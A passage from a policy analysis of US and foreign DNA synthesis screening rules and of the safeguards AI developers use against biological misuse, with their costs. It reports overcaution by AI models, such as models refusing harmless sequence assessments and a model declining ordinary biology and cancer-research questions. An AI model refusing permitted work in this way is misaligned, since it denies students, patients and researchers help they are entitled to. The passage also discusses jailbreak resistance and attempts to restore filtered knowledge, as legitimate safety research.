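- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them. It will also test suppliers and their software by simulating bad orders. The verified software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve. If this works, a refused order will give investigators a lead.

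The penalties fall mainly on buyers. The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government. A violation can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. This could take little work if the purchasing system simply blocks other suppliers, but 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers.

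The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Few people planning an attack hold a federal grant, so the policy would protect the public mainly by leading suppliers to screen all their customers. The policy encourages suppliers to do this, but NTI points out that they are not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Even a supplier that serves both grantees and private customers could run the cheap software on every order and the expensive customer checks only on grantees. This is why, in RAND's model, a funding condition would stop far fewer attacks than a mandate.

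### What changed from the 2024 framework

The policy replaces the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House science office (OSTP) released in April 2024. The framework was also a funding condition, but it relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), federally funded buyers could comply by finding a declaration on the supplier's website. Suppliers could choose any screening software but had to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the centre's guide for suppliers, *Providers* (2025).

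Under self-attestation, a careful supplier could not show that it was better than a careless one. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) therefore recommended that grantees buy only from suppliers that had passed an independent test by January 2026. NSTM-6 adopts this principle but assigns the testing to NIST, and it takes full effect 21 months after that date.

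The move from one policy to the other shows how unclear rules create costs. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and they missed their deadline by 15 months. The old framework contained a tougher standard that was due to start on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) explains in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Officials had promised guidance on how to do this before the start date, but had issued none with eleven days left.

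That autumn, suppliers had to decide whether to pay for new software and expert reviewers to meet a standard that nobody had explained, in a framework that the government had said it would replace. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* had already warned customers to expect stricter screening of short pieces. NSTM-6 replaced the framework 23 days after the deadline and started a new timetable. The confusion did not make an attack harder, but suppliers that prepared early may have to redo some of the work, and those that waited risked breaking the rules. Nobody has published an estimate of what this cost.

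### The bills in Congress

A future administration could revise NSTM-6 as easily as this one replaced the 2024 framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" in its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and urged Congress to put the funding condition into law. Suppliers are more likely to invest in screening if they expect the rule to last.

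The main proposal for mandatory screening is S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesisers to people in the United States, including foreign companies. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers. Officials would audit them and test them at random, and courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. The bill also provides a way to detect orders split between suppliers, which no single supplier could spot.

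As introduced, the bill has some gaps. It does not expressly require suppliers to keep records of their orders, although NSTM-6 does. It covers sales to people in the United States but not American suppliers' exports, which NTI wants Congress to include. It also gives NIST substantial new work without authorising any money for it.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, on the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that members introduced it on 31 August and sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them.

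H.R. 3029 has got further because it requires less. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) would have NIST research screening methods, convene a group of suppliers, customers and universities to agree on best practices, and report to Congress within 18 months of the group's first meeting. Nobody would have to follow the results. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which is behind the bill, describes it in *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The House passed the bill in July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the next day, according to BillTrack50.

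| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 | H.R. 3029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients of federal life-science funding | All who sell synthetic DNA or synthesisers to people in the US | Nobody |
| Who checks suppliers | The suppliers themselves | NIST | Official auditors and testers | Nobody |
| Shortest sequence covered | 200 nucleotides, with stricter rules due in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department | None |
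| Status | Replaced | In force in stages until October 2027 | In Senate committee | Passed the House, in Senate committee |

None of the three bills is likely to become law this year. Legis1 reports that members of the House's biotechnology caucus do not plan to push new legislation before the end of 2026. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI is aiming for a combined law early in the next Congress.

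H.R. 3029 would be a poor substitute for a mandate, but it would be useful alongside one because both NSTM-6 and S. 3741 depend on standards that NIST has yet to write. The bill authorises $5 million a year for the work from 2027 to 2031. The money would come out of funds already authorised for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

### Rules in other places

The European Union's proposed Biotech Act is the nearest foreign equivalent to S. 3741. IFP describes it as a largely deregulatory package that still makes screening a core security provision. This may help the Act politically, because it would add a duty for DNA suppliers while removing other duties from the biotechnology industry.

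Britain still relies on voluntary guidance. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* presents this approach as building on existing controls over who may hold certain pathogens and toxins. Britain's biological security strategy names mandatory screening as a priority, and by August 2026 ministers were considering a law. New Zealand has introduced legislation with screening requirements.

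California already has a narrower law, which does not mention makers of benchtop synthesisers. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, the state's two public university systems responded to it with purchasing guidance and an online dashboard of suppliers that meet the industry consortium's criteria. Gammack writes that another California measure, Assembly Bill 1864, seeks similar requirements to S. 3741 within the state.

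Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requirements for access to the US market could spread screening abroad through commercial incentives, without a treaty. This is plausible for suppliers that want American customers, but it would have little effect on foreign companies that sell only at home.

### One official list and government-tested tools

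An official list of sequences of concern would remove much of the uncertainty that suppliers complain about most. They would know what they had to flag, and their customers could predict which orders would need paperwork. A precise list could also reduce false alarms and so lower the cost of expert review.

The list need not be very long. IFP notes that only about 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause human disease, and that a small fraction of them threaten public health, agriculture or national security. NIST could also build on the sequences the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium has already categorised.

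An official list risks becoming the limit of what anyone looks for. A supplier that has checked the list has met its legal duty and has less reason to investigate an order that seems odd but matches nothing on it. The list will also lag behind biology, particularly as AI produces sequences unlike any in nature. To reduce this lag, S. 3741 includes an expedited procedure for adding sequences provisionally. This makes the list safer but less predictable, because a provisional addition could suddenly cause a laboratory's routine order to be flagged.

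Suppliers that use government-tested software don't have to prove that their system is good enough. This would help small suppliers most, since they could install a free tool that NIST had verified and avoid a large fixed cost. It would also make competition fairer, because a company could no longer save money by using a tool that flags almost nothing.

If most of the market uses a few approved tools, a fault in one of them affects many suppliers at once, so testing has to continue after approval and NIST has to be able to withdraw approval quickly. NIST could also become a bottleneck. No supplier can qualify under NSTM-6 until there is verified software to use, yet the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warns that NIST has a lot to do in very little time and may not get the money.

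Underfunding this work would be a false economy, because a delay at NIST would cost every supplier and grantee waiting for an answer. The $5 million a year in H.R. 3029 is less than a third of what RAND expects European authorities to spend on running either a funding condition or a mandate, though the comparison is rough because the EU has many national authorities to pay.

### Fewer checks on known customers

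With a shared credential, one trusted organisation would check a researcher once and every supplier would accept the result. IFP notes that such a system could reveal suspicious patterns across suppliers that no single company would notice. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a shared credential that would also cover AI platforms.

A credential that let three suppliers rely on one initial check of a customer would save only about $28 in staff time, based on the cost of about $14 per check by a human expert in the study by Acelas and colleagues. If AI brings the cost of each check down to $1.18, the saving falls to less than $3. The credential also wouldn't show why a customer wants a particular sequence, and establishing that is often the slowest part of a review. Its main advantages would be shorter waits for researchers and better information for investigators.

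Shared credentials also concentrate risk, because one that was stolen or issued by mistake would work at every supplier. The issuing organisation would hold sensitive information about who works on what, and would need a quick way to cancel a credential when someone changes jobs.

S. 3741 lets suppliers offer faster review to institutions with a record of legitimacy, such as accredited universities, so that reviewers can spend more time on customers they know less about. However, faster review doesn't stop an insider at a respected institution, and could make it easier for that person to get material. It also favours established universities over start-ups, which already find it harder to show that they are genuine. Regulators could reduce both problems by speeding up only the identity check, while still asking why the customer needs the sequence, and by letting new companies earn the same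 treatment after a number of orders that raise no concerns.

Exemptions matter more for cost. The bill would exempt clearly harmless sequences and products from customer screening, which would mostly let suppliers keep their present practice of investigating only flagged orders. On the British estimates, a rule requiring the full check for every order would raise the average cost of customer checks from £0.95 to £73 an order. The 2024 framework went further and let suppliers skip legitimacy checks for sequences that met the definition of concern but posed no known risk.

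Every exemption depends on someone correctly judging that a sequence is harmless, including in combination with others. Record-keeping is a good safeguard against mistakes because it lets investigators return to an order that raised no alarm at the time. However, it requires suppliers to hold customers' confidential designs for years. S. 3741 would protect customer information submitted to the government from public records requests, but suppliers would still have to keep their own copies secure.

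### Time to prepare and a single set of rules

Phased deadlines let suppliers spread out their spending, train reviewers and learn from early mistakes, but the old gaps stay open in the meantime. NSTM-6's 340 days seem a reasonable compromise in principle, but a long lead time is little use if the guidance arrives at the end of it, as became clear in October 2026.

A better method would start the compliance period when the guidance is published. For example, suppliers could have six months from the day NIST has both published its standards and verified at least two screening tools. An underfunded agency could then delay the rule indefinitely, so the law would also need a fallback date on which a simpler standard applies. S. 3741 does not link the compliance period to the guidance. It does give suppliers that fail an audit a grace period to fix the problems, but its clause on lawsuits cites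 the wrong paragraph for that period and appears to let the government sue before it ends. The clause is worth correcting because a small supplier could face a $750,000 penalty.

The bill also calls for a "sandbox", a setting in which NIST and outside experts can test tools and ways of governing biotechnology. Unlike many regulatory sandboxes in finance and other industries, it would not give companies temporary relief from rules. Its value would be in testing how many honest orders a proposed standard would flag, before every supplier had to adopt the standard. But the sandbox and the screening rules are both due within a year of the law passing, so the first rules would be finished before the sandbox had produced many results. Those results could not shape the rules until the first two-yearly review.

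A single national rule would save suppliers from having to follow several state laws. The cost of complying with each additional law is mostly fixed, so it hurts small companies more. If complying with one more state's law cost $10,000 in legal and staff time, it would add $5 to each order for a supplier with 2,000 orders a year, and two cents for one with 500,000.

S. 3741 may not deliver this saving. It would replace voluntary federal guidance, but it contains no clause overriding state law, so California could still set different requirements. Adding such a clause would lower costs, but it would also stop states from filling the gap if the federal rule turned out to be weak or officials left it unfinished. Congress could limit this risk by overriding state laws only once the federal rules are in force.

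### Benchtop synthesisers

Under the 2024 framework, manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers were to attest that they followed its rules, and sequence screening on their machines was due to start in October 2026. NSTM-6 is stricter, since a machine may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The burden depends on how the controls are designed. If a machine needs a live connection for every job, a network fault can stop an experiment, and companies may worry about sending confidential sequences to an outside server. IFP believes modern cryptography can solve these problems, even for machines that are never connected to a network. It also argues that building controls into new machines now will be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

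The policy's main omission is machines already in laboratories. Gronvall points out that it covers only new ones, and merely encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. A public buy-back scheme would cost least now, while there are few machines. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines, so such a scheme may not come soon.

### The public list of certified suppliers

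Grantees cannot obey NSTM-6 unless they know which suppliers are certified. A public list is the cheapest way to inform them, and it rewards screening by sending customers to the suppliers that do it. But an attacker can also use the list to avoid certified suppliers, which weakens screening considerably in the earlier model.

This conflict is worse under a funding condition than under a mandate. When screening is optional for part of the market, a domestic supplier's absence from the list suggests that it may be legally selling without checks. Under a universal mandate, every lawful domestic supplier should be on the list, so the list reveals much less. Foreign suppliers and those breaking the law could still be identified by their absence, but officials could use the same list to find them.

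Keeping the list private would probably not work for long, because thousands of universities, hospitals and companies need it. Instead, each supplier could give its own customers a certificate that NIST can confirm, with no central list to browse. Buyers would then have to ask suppliers one by one, which would take honest laboratories a little time and slow down an attacker's search, though it wouldn't stop anyone willing to ask. Whatever form the list takes, an attacker couldn't be certain that an uncertified supplier doesn't screen, because some suppliers screen well without seeking certification.

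If officials have to choose, they should publish the list. Buyers certainly need it, while the deterrent effect of uncertainty is still mostly an assumption in a model. The large suppliers have also been advertising for years that they screen.

### Support for a mandate and the objections that remain

The open letter of June 2026, organised by the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, shows how broad support for a mandate has become. Its signatories include the heads of the leading AI companies and of DNA suppliers, former White House officials, and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The letter, printed in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asks Congress to act in the current session to require screening of both DNA orders and the equipment for making DNA. It also asks for mandatory records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets through.

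The letter calls for a consistent national standard to avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws, yet it also invites states to adopt their own requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. This makes sense as a way to keep up pressure while Congress is slow, but those guidelines keep changing. A state that had copied the 2024 framework in June would have had an outdated law by November.

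AI companies can easily support the idea because they would pay almost none of the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that NSTM-6 places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Support from DNA suppliers is more informative because they would have to pay, although critics suspect the largest suppliers of wanting to burden smaller rivals.

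Some of the remaining objections apply to any screening law. Gronvall stresses that American rules stop at the border and that there are other ways to alter DNA. Both points are true, and they limit how much a mandate can achieve. They are weaker as reasons to prefer a funding condition, which has the same limits and also leaves out private customers.

Esvelt's concern that the 50-nucleotide threshold is too high is harder to answer, because a lower one would cover many more cheap orders, including those for routine diagnostic tests. IFP reports that one free tool can screen sequences as short as 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. Testing that claim on real orders before anyone changes the threshold would be a good first project for NIST's sandbox.

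The old objection that regulation is too static also still has merit. A law should therefore set the duty to screen and leave the list, the threshold and the software standards to rules that officials can update. S. 3741 does this and requires a review at least every two years, compared with every four under NSTM-6. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a broader biosecurity strategy, but sets no date by which Congress must decide whether suppliers should keep paying for it.

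## What can be asked of AI developers, and at what cost

NSTM-6 and the Senate bill put duties on people who buy and sell synthetic DNA, although much of the recent worry is about AI. A test from law and economics assigns a duty to the least-cost avoider, meaning whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Manta, in *Best Cost Avoider*, traces the idea to *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi.

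Suppose smoke from a factory does £1,000 of damage to the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could prevent this with a £50 filter, or the laundry could buy a £300 dryer. Under the test, the factory has the duty to act, whichever business was there first. Making both act would waste £300, because the filter alone prevents the damage.

### Who can prevent an attack most cheaply

The supplier is the least-cost avoider for a dangerous DNA order. It sees the exact sequence and can check it for about £0.10. An AI developer sees only a conversation, often on a subject that thousands of students also ask about, and can't tell whether the user will ever order anything. The developer is better placed to intervene while an attacker is still planning and has not contacted a supplier. It may also notice a plan that needs no synthetic DNA, such as one that relies on a live pathogen.

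The laundry example is simpler because either business could prevent all the damage alone. Neither DNA suppliers nor AI developers can do that, so the cost of each safeguard has to be justified by how much it reduces the harm that remains once the other is in place. The earlier model can be used to estimate that remaining harm roughly. Suppose again that 5% of attackers who obtain DNA succeed in the laboratory without AI, and that only 44% obtain it when 80% of suppliers screen. Suppose also that safeguards on AI models remove all the help they would give attackers. The table shows the share of attackers who succeed.

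| | AI makes laboratory success 1.4 times as likely | AI makes it 5 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 7.0% | 25% |
| AI safeguards only | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| DNA screening only | 3.1% | 11% |
| Both | 2.2% | 2.2% |

If AI helps attackers only a little, AI safeguards alone stop two in every hundred attackers from succeeding, but fewer than one if suppliers already screen. If AI helps a lot, the safeguards stop almost nine even with screening in place. Screening stops nearly three more in either case. Both duties are therefore worth having if they are cheap, but whether an expensive duty on AI developers is worthwhile depends on how much AI helps attackers.

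The table overstates the benefit of AI safeguards, because an attacker can choose another model. If half of attackers used an equally good model with no safeguards, the share who succeed in the last row of the second column would be 6.6% instead of 2.2%.

### Do AI companies want others to pay?

The AI executives who signed the open letter in June 2026 would pay almost none of the cost of DNA screening, so a sceptic might suspect them of trying to take pressure off their own products. They do have that incentive, because AI safeguards prevent less harm once DNA suppliers screen (see table), which weakens the case for restricting models.

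But the companies' behaviour doesn't fit the suspicion very well. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month as the letter, mentions DNA screening only in passing. Most of its five-part plan concerns what OpenAI and its partners would do with OpenAI's own models, so it is partly an advertisement for them. In an essay quoted in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for governments to have the power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5 that month with almost all biology requests blocked, which annoyed paying customers.

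Voluntary sacrifices are weaker evidence of an AI company's good faith than support for binding rules, because the company can drop them when a rival gains ground. But a company's motive for backing DNA screening matters less than it seems, because suppliers can check DNA orders more cheaply than anyone else even if that motive is selfish.

### Six safeguards

Developers have six main safeguards. These differ most in what happens to them when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model on their own computers, and nobody can recall the copies.

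| Safeguard | Who bears most of the cost | After the weights are released |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users with harmless questions | Easily undone |
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | The developer, and biologists | Stops working, since it runs on the developer's computers |
| Removing hazardous material from training data | The developer, and specialists in the removed subjects | Largely survives |
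| Verified access for biologists | Applicants, and the staff who check them | Stops working |
| Testing before release | The developer | Can prevent a release but not undo one |
| Incident reporting | The developer | Mostly stops, since nobody sees how people use the copies |

Refusal training is the oldest of these safeguards. The developer trains the model on examples to decline certain requests itself, which adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. However, the model may also refuse harmless requests, and how often this happens varies widely between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models by having them assess both toxin sequences and harmless ones. Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins (76.4%) but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused none of either.

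Opus refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences as Sonnet, though the two models were almost equally cautious about toxins. Under a rule that counted only refusals of dangerous requests, they would score about the same, and most of the burden would go unmeasured. The figures come from one unusual task, and separate filters may have caused some of the refusals.

### Classifiers and who they block

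A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers as they pass through the developer's computers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes adding classifiers because refusal training left models vulnerable to jailbreaks. An early prototype was robust, but it refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power.

Classifiers have since become much cheaper to run and refuse fewer harmless queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first full version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer version, reports that these drawbacks limited the first version's use in practice. In the newer version, a check that takes very little computing screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger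 classifier. This version adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use.

If a developer spends $5 billion a year on running its models, a made-up but plausible figure, the extra cost would fall from almost $1.2 billion to $50 million, which it could easily afford. The average refusal rate could understate how often biologists are wrongly refused. If 1% of harmless queries are about biology and all the mistaken refusals fall on them, the classifier wrongly refuses 5% of harmless biology queries.

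These figures are also for a narrower filter than the one on Anthropic's strongest public model. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers covered almost all of biology and passed blocked requests to Opus 5, a less capable model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collects complaints from July 2026, including a post by the immunologist Derya Unutmaz saying that the model would not list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research.

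An anonymous biologist, in a post published by Cremieux, considers this a warning about regulation. If a law held every new model to the standard applied to Fable 5 at launch, people would not be able to ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The biologist also accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of biological competence.

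Anthropic defends the broad filter on the grounds that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's release to everyone by weeks or months. It retrained the classifier in August 2026, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. This mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic advises on its help page against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development.

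So the burden had become much smaller overall, but it fell on the people whose work might produce the next vaccine. They could still use Opus, but they lost whatever the strongest model could do that Opus couldn't. That loss grows whenever the strongest model improves and the permitted one doesn't.

### Verified access

Verified access is meant to give those people the stronger model back. The developer checks who they are and what they are working on, then lifts some of the restrictions. OpenAI launched its biology model GPT-Rosalind this way. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for its general-purpose models. Organisations have to give details of themselves and their intended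 uses to get access.

Anthropic took longer to give researchers access to its best model. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biology and chemistry researchers could use only Opus-class models while the company and the US government set up an access programme. *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced the programme and said that scientists would soon be able to enrol. Vetted organisations can now apply for the strongest version, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Many researchers therefore had to wait months after Fable's launch for a route to the best model, which probably burdened them more than any form they had to fill in.

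Checking users should cost AI developers less than it costs DNA suppliers, because a supplier may have to review each flagged order, whereas a developer can check a laboratory once and then let it ask thousands of questions. If a check costs €100 and the laboratory sends 5,000 requests a year, the check adds two cents to each request. Verified access also uses very little computing. OpenAI's biodefence plan combines it with monitoring and the ability to narrow or withdraw access, so a mistaken approval need not be permanent.

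Students, new companies and researchers at little-known institutions lose the most when access is restricted, and they also struggle to prove to DNA suppliers that they are legitimate. OpenAI's *Request access* says that GPT-Rosalind is a limited release and that the company may not be able to admit everyone who applies. A duty to offer verified access would be more useful if it included a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Without them, a developer could meet the duty by approving a few famous companies.

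### Teaching a model less

All the safeguards described so far leave the knowledge in the model. Developers can instead remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words).

The filter had two stages. First, a simple search flagged the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological warning words, and let the rest through. A small AI classifier could then read the flagged documents and decide which were really hazardous. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

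Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A complete run used 80 advanced chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,880 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost under $9,000.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with questions on harmless topics close to dangerous ones. On the harder of two versions, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they performed about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, using about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Some of those also wore off when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, whereas the filtered models still lacked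 the knowledge after the same training.

Ten thousand training steps is not a lot in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. They expect finding good training material to be the larger obstacle. The research set they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. This would add meaningfully to an attacker's costs, though a well-funded group could pay it.

Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still use hazardous information from a document it is given, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. An attempt to go further by training models on false biology failed, and often increased their knowledge. The models were also small and weak even for 2025, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work. The study provides good evidence that giving a model knowledge it lacks is harder than undoing its refusals, but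 much weaker evidence about how a leading model would behave.

The claim that filtering doesn't reduce other abilities also needs a qualification. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their biology test because those subjects overlap with what they were trying to remove. A filtered model wouldn't refuse a virologist's question, but its answer would probably be poor. A developer that keeps its weights private could solve this by giving verified users a library of the missing documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Someone who downloads an open model wouldn't get that library from the developer.

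When the study came out, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained in detail what they removed or how well it worked. A rule requiring them to publish these details would be useful and impose little burden. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, so small developers need not start from nothing. Donors similarly now provide free software for DNA screening.

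Since then, part of the debate has moved from filtering data to controlling who can access it. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers backed a proposal in *Science* that governments should restrict a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data, as they already do with health records. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author of the proposal, argues that it isn't enough for careful developers to leave virology out of their training data, because if the data stays public, somebody else can add it to their model later (Newsmax, *Scientists*, 2026).

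### Testing and reporting

Testing models before release doesn't require refusing any user's request, and question-and-answer tests use very little computing. Tests that involve people are the expensive part. If all 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had attended every session, they would have spent almost 24,000 hours on it. At $25 an hour, that is about $600,000, before the cost of staff, equipment and materials. A company that earns billions can pay for such a trial every year, but a university team could not pay for one. It would make sense for governments to fund large trials and for developers to provide the models and run the cheaper tests.

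Authorities learn from incident reports what people are trying to do with AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a voluntary report on misuse of its models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days. It described five in detail, all involving working scientists, and could not tell whether any of the scientists meant harm.

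At that rate there would be around 425 cases a year. If each took a specialist two days, four full-time investigators could handle them, which is a small cost for a large company. Finding the cases is harder, because the developer has to search its users' conversations. Some business customers don't want a developer to keep any of their data. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 includes a plan to hold records on infrastructure that the customer controls.

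Because intent is uncertain, if developers had to report every worrying conversation, honest researchers might avoid sensitive but valuable subjects, and officials would receive hundreds of reports that lead nowhere. A better rule would require prompt reports of serious cases, such as dangerous work by someone hiding their identity, and yearly totals for the rest. The prompt reports would be most useful if officials could compare them with refused DNA orders, because a worrying conversation and a worrying order from the same person are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

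### Biological AI models

Stewart reports in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that only 3% of biological design tools had safeguards in 2025. Many of these tools come from small academic teams that publish a model alongside a paper and then move on to the next project. These teams have no staff to vet users and may have no servers to run a classifier.

Few AI biological tools seem to need strict control. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 of the most advanced, and RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results. They rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case review. The other 29, about half, received neither rating. The share of high-risk tools among all biological models is probably lower, since the survey covered only leading ones.

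There is a case for limiting managed access to the riskiest tools. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* describes a range of choices between a fully open model and a closed one. For example, a developer might publish the paper but keep the weights private, or let registered users run the model on a server. If the rule covered only red-rated tools, 44 of the 57 could stay as open as they are now. A similar limit on access to data would leave most biological data public, as the *Science* proposal recommends.

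Supporters of open science have good objections. When a model is open, other scientists can check, correct and build on it without asking permission. Closed access favours people the gatekeeper has heard of, so laboratories in poorer countries would probably lose most. The *Science* authors share this worry and want governments to ensure that the rules don't exclude researchers in those countries. Deciding what to restrict is also hard. Pannu acknowledges that no framework with expert backing yet identifies which datasets are dangerous, so developers decide for themselves.

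Managed access is also less useful for tools that have already been released. Stewart notes that eight of the 13 red-rated tools are already open source, and a new rule would not retrieve the existing copies. Restricting these tools now would burden honest users and barely inconvenience anyone else. A rule could still cover later versions and new data, which matters if those are much more capable.

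Managed access for future high-risk models therefore seems justified, provided that the academic teams that build them don't have to run it. If 1,000 people a year applied to use a model and each check cost €100, the total would be €100,000 a year, which in many countries is enough to employ a researcher. A public repository could do the checks for many models, as governments already do for sensitive health data, and each team would only have to deposit its model there. In Calabresi's terms, the repository would be the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

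The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites evaluations in which general-purpose agents could already choose and operate several biological tools, at least for the first steps, and warns that agents may weaken the limits on restricted tools. But a beginner who needs an agent to run an open biological model has to go through the agent's developer, whose classifier can intervene. Safeguards on general-purpose models may therefore provide some of the protection that the biological models lack, though not against an expert who can run the tools without an agent.

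### Laws that exempt small developers

Current laws on advanced AI spare most of these teams entirely, because they apply only to large developers or large models.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties relevant here | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical incidents within 15 days; publish a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2026 |
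| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation for most; risk assessment, testing and incident reports for the largest | August 2025 |

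A revenue threshold is an effective way to limit the burden. If compliance cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company above the threshold. These laws mostly require developers to explain, test and report what they do, which has very little effect on ordinary users. None requires developers to block biology questions.

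Sudden orders can be a much greater burden than standing duties. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control order, and according to NDTV Profit, users got Fable back only around the start of July. Every customer lost Fable for nearly three weeks, including the great majority who had no interest in biology.

Company size is a good basis for exemptions only to the extent that it tracks danger. It would be a very poor one in the DNA trade, because an attacker could order from a small exempt supplier. It works better for general-purpose AI, because the most capable models have usually come from companies that spend enormous sums on training.

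Thresholds based on training compute and developer revenue hardly work for biological models. The genome model Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fiftieth of California's threshold and a fifth of the higher of the EU's thresholds. A developer with no revenue could also produce one of the most powerful tools in the field. NTI's *Risky Business* reads the EU's disclosure rules for generative AI as covering biological tools, but those rules apply to general-purpose models, and it is doubtful whether a model that handles only DNA counts as one. NTI itself criticises current regulation for overlooking what makes these tools different.

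It would be better to base scrutiny on what a model can do than to lower the thresholds, because lower thresholds would cover hundreds of harmless models along with the few dangerous ones. RAND is planning a free calculator in which developers of biological tools enter a model's features and get an estimate of its risk, though the estimate isn't meant to certify safety. A funder could ask every grantee to use the calculator before release, and ask for more only when the result is red or amber. This would take most teams about an hour.

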